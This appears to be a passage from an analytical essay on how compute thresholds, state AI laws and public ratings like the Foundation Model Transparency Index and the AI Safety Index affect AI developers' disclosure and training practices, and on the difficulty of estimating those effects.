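Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10^24 training operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists the same figure, along with 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, although OpenAI hasn't published that model's size or how much data it was trained on. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that used 9 × 10^24 operations could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. Errors of that size would spread out the estimates so much that a real cluster of models below the legal threshold wouldn't be visible.

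Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, can also create a false pile-up below the legal line. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the Act's Recital 111 counts computation for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data before deployment, so a developer can't escape the duties by moving work out of pretraining. But outsiders who use the formula count only pretraining. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, its total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over the legal line, but the outside estimate is below it. Developers have had strong reasons to use more computation for reinforcement learning anyway, so an apparent excess below the line could have nothing to do with the law. The legal total excludes the computation a model uses to think longer when it answers users, so a developer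 that relied on that instead could really stay under the line.

Leading developers probably have little interest in staying below the compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, while the threshold has stayed fixed. A company that held its compute constant for two years would end up using one-sixteenth as much as the leaders. Crossing the threshold is also not final, because a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. Any bunching just below the threshold is therefore most likely among developers of second-tier models, who lose little by making a training run slightly smaller.

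A researcher who finds an excess of models trained with just under 10^25 operations should check for the same excess among models from before 2023, when European lawmakers had not yet settled on that number. Developers also like round numbers, so some might have planned for about 10^25 operations without any law. Subtracting the earlier excess from the later one would remove the effect of that preference from the estimate.

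### American laws with different starting dates

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the compute threshold for reporting requirements, so developers could have begun responding to it before California acted. President Trump revoked those requirements in January 2025.

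A bunching test at the $500 million revenue threshold would have hardly any data, even though companies know their revenue much more accurately than outsiders know their training compute. Few developers train enormous models with modest revenue. Those that do would have to turn down income to stay below the threshold, and few would do that to avoid publishing a safety document.

The state laws' different starting dates are hard to use to estimate their effects, because a law in one state can change what a developer does in all of them. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while the New York law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. If these laws regulated hospitals, researchers could use New York as a control for California during 2026. But OpenAI sells the same models in all three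 states, and anyone in New York can read the framework that California requires a large developer to publish on how it handles catastrophic risks. The companies covered by New York's law will already meet many of its requirements when it takes effect, so comparing them before and after January 2027 would show a small effect even if the California law had a large one.

The state laws differ in some details, which could help researchers estimate their effects. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will give them 72 hours, so researchers could check whether companies report incidents faster from January. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A study of either change would still have no unaffected group of large developers for comparison, and critical incidents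 may be too rare to estimate average reporting time reliably.

Comparing developers above and below the revenue threshold avoids the problem of geography. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations faces much lighter duties than one with $600 million and a similar model. But few such companies exist, and one that expects to cross the threshold next year has good reason to prepare now.

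### Firms that received an environmental rating

Companies have no legal duty to respond to public ratings. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) is the best-known test of whether they respond anyway. It covers several hundred firms and the environmental ratings that KLD Research and Analytics, a rating agency, produced for socially responsible investors. When KLD expanded its coverage, many firms received a rating for the first time. This is close to a natural experiment, because the firms had not asked to be rated.

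In a difference-in-differences comparison, newly rated firms with poor ratings reduced their toxic emissions more than both unrated firms and newly rated firms with better ratings. Emissions can fall quickly because some changes are cheap. One manufacturer of electrical equipment, for instance, reduced its copper emissions by lowering its margin of error in cutting wire from 10% to 7%.

KLD's decision to expand was unrelated to any one firm's plans, but KLD did not assign poor ratings at random. Firms with poor ratings probably polluted more before they were rated and had more easy ways to cut pollution. If heavy polluters were already improving faster than other firms, the comparison would overstate the rating's effect. The fairest control for a poorly rated firm is an unrated firm that would also have received a poor rating.

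Even that control group may respond to the ratings. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, found that firms often reduced emissions when more of their peers were rated, and that even unrated firms could do so. An unrated firm may copy its competitors or cut emissions because it expects to be rated next, which makes the effect of ratings look too small. The pattern varied with the kind of rating and with local competition and regulation, so there is no simple way to correct for it in other studies.

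A good rating can also make conduct worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of corporate giving in which firms gave less after being rated as generous. The researchers suspect that managers worried about looking careless with shareholders' money. These firms had given more than others for many years before the rating, so the drop is unlikely to be a return to normal after one unusual year.

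### What AI companies disclose

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) rates AI developers on how much they disclose, and also aims to encourage them to share more. Each edition of the index has 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses how much compute it used, and a company's score is the number it satisfies.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Change in method |
|---|---|---|---|
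| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | – |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | New and stricter indicators; researchers gathered the information on six companies |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that the index increased disclosure. The indicators had not changed, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of them in reports they wrote for the index. Without the index, they would have had little reason to release that information when they did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests, more cautiously, that the index and other interventions together improved transparency.

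The later 17-point fall is harder to interpret because both the indicators and the set of companies changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a reversal of progress, but roughly half of it comes from four companies scored for the first time that year: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would have been about 49. Stricter indicators could account for much of the rest of the fall.

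Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but not in 2025. Stricter indicators also can't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points while IBM's score rose to 95. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The effect of the 2024 edition may therefore have been partly temporary.

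Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. AI21 Labs' rise fits Chatterji and Toffel's finding that low scorers catch up, but the company also sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies tend to disclose more. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones.

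Using the four newcomers as controls would require a "before" score, but nobody measured their disclosure in 2023 or 2024. Researchers could create one by applying the old indicators to archived documents. They would also have to assume that, without the index, a consumer image company such as Midjourney would have followed the same path as Google. The indicators are public, so an unrated company can read them and prepare. The first edition also influenced the European AI Act's transparency requirements, which apply to developers whether or not the index covers them.

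### What happened to safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring what companies do. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, collects evidence on each company, and outside experts grade it in six areas, including testing for dangerous abilities and protection of whistleblowers. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies, and this one, the fourth, covers nine. The table compares it with the third edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and shows which companies answered the institute's survey.

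| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 2025 only |
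| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | Not in 2026 |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C on a difference of 0.03 points, which is too small to mean anything. Between the two editions, two of the eight experts left and one joined, and each expert decides how to weight the indicators. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the "current harms" area. Those additions probably don't explain the general decline, because average grades in that area rose slightly, while those for risk assessment fell by more than half a point.

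Meta's score rose when it began answering the survey, and xAI's fell when it stopped. Both changes may partly reflect disclosure, because answering is one of the indicators and the answers give the experts evidence they would otherwise lack. But DeepSeek's score fell even further than xAI's with no change in its participation, and Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework.

The two editions happen to fall on either side of January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If the quality of those frameworks had improved, one would expect their grades in that area to rise more than those of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have no published framework. On the grade-point scale, the five went from an average of 1.90 to 1.94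 and the other three from 0.23 to 0.47, so

(1.94 − 1.90) − (0.47 − 0.23) = −0.20

This does not indicate that frameworks improved, but it is a poor estimate of the law's effect. The entire gain in the comparison group came from Alibaba, which rose from F to D− without publishing a framework. The institute says Alibaba's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. Some companies had also probably responded by the December edition, since the European duties had already begun and California's governor had signed SB 53 in September 2025.

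Unrated developers would make a weak comparison group for this index too. The institute chooses companies mainly for the strength of their models, so those left out are usually smaller or further behind. Mistral scored 0.33 on its first appearance, but the effect of ratings can't be inferred from that, since DeepSeek had already been rated and scored only slightly higher. An index could create a better comparison by deliberately imitating KLD's expansion. If 20 midsize developers were eligible, its makers could privately score all of them, publish the scores of ten chosen at random, and score all 20 again a year later.

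### Changes in documents and changes in training

A company can gain points on the Transparency Index without changing how it trains its models. In 2024, for example, several companies earned points by clarifying that they did not use human labor to create training data, which was presumably already true. Wan and colleagues report that companies also set up internal procedures for preparing these disclosures, which changes how developers work but not what their models learn. The index might lead a company to drop a data source it would be embarrassed to disclose, but the scores can't show whether any company has done so.

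The Safety Index includes models' results on safety tests, but the institute relies mainly on public information and says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Fuller frameworks are also weak evidence of safer training. While companies were publishing them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some cited what competitors might do. SB 53 may have contributed, since it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less.

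There is fairly good evidence that ratings changed what companies disclose, at least for a while, and suggestive evidence that laws did too. None of it shows a change in training data, rewards or the amount of compute, which are among the things companies disclose least.

European regulators are in a better position to find out. The AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models, including models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, to document their training methods, data and compute and to give these records to the Commission's AI Office on request. The office could use them to run the bunching test on developers' own compute figures instead of outside estimates, and to count post-training compute properly. It could also check whether a developer changed its data or safety training shortly before a legal deadline.
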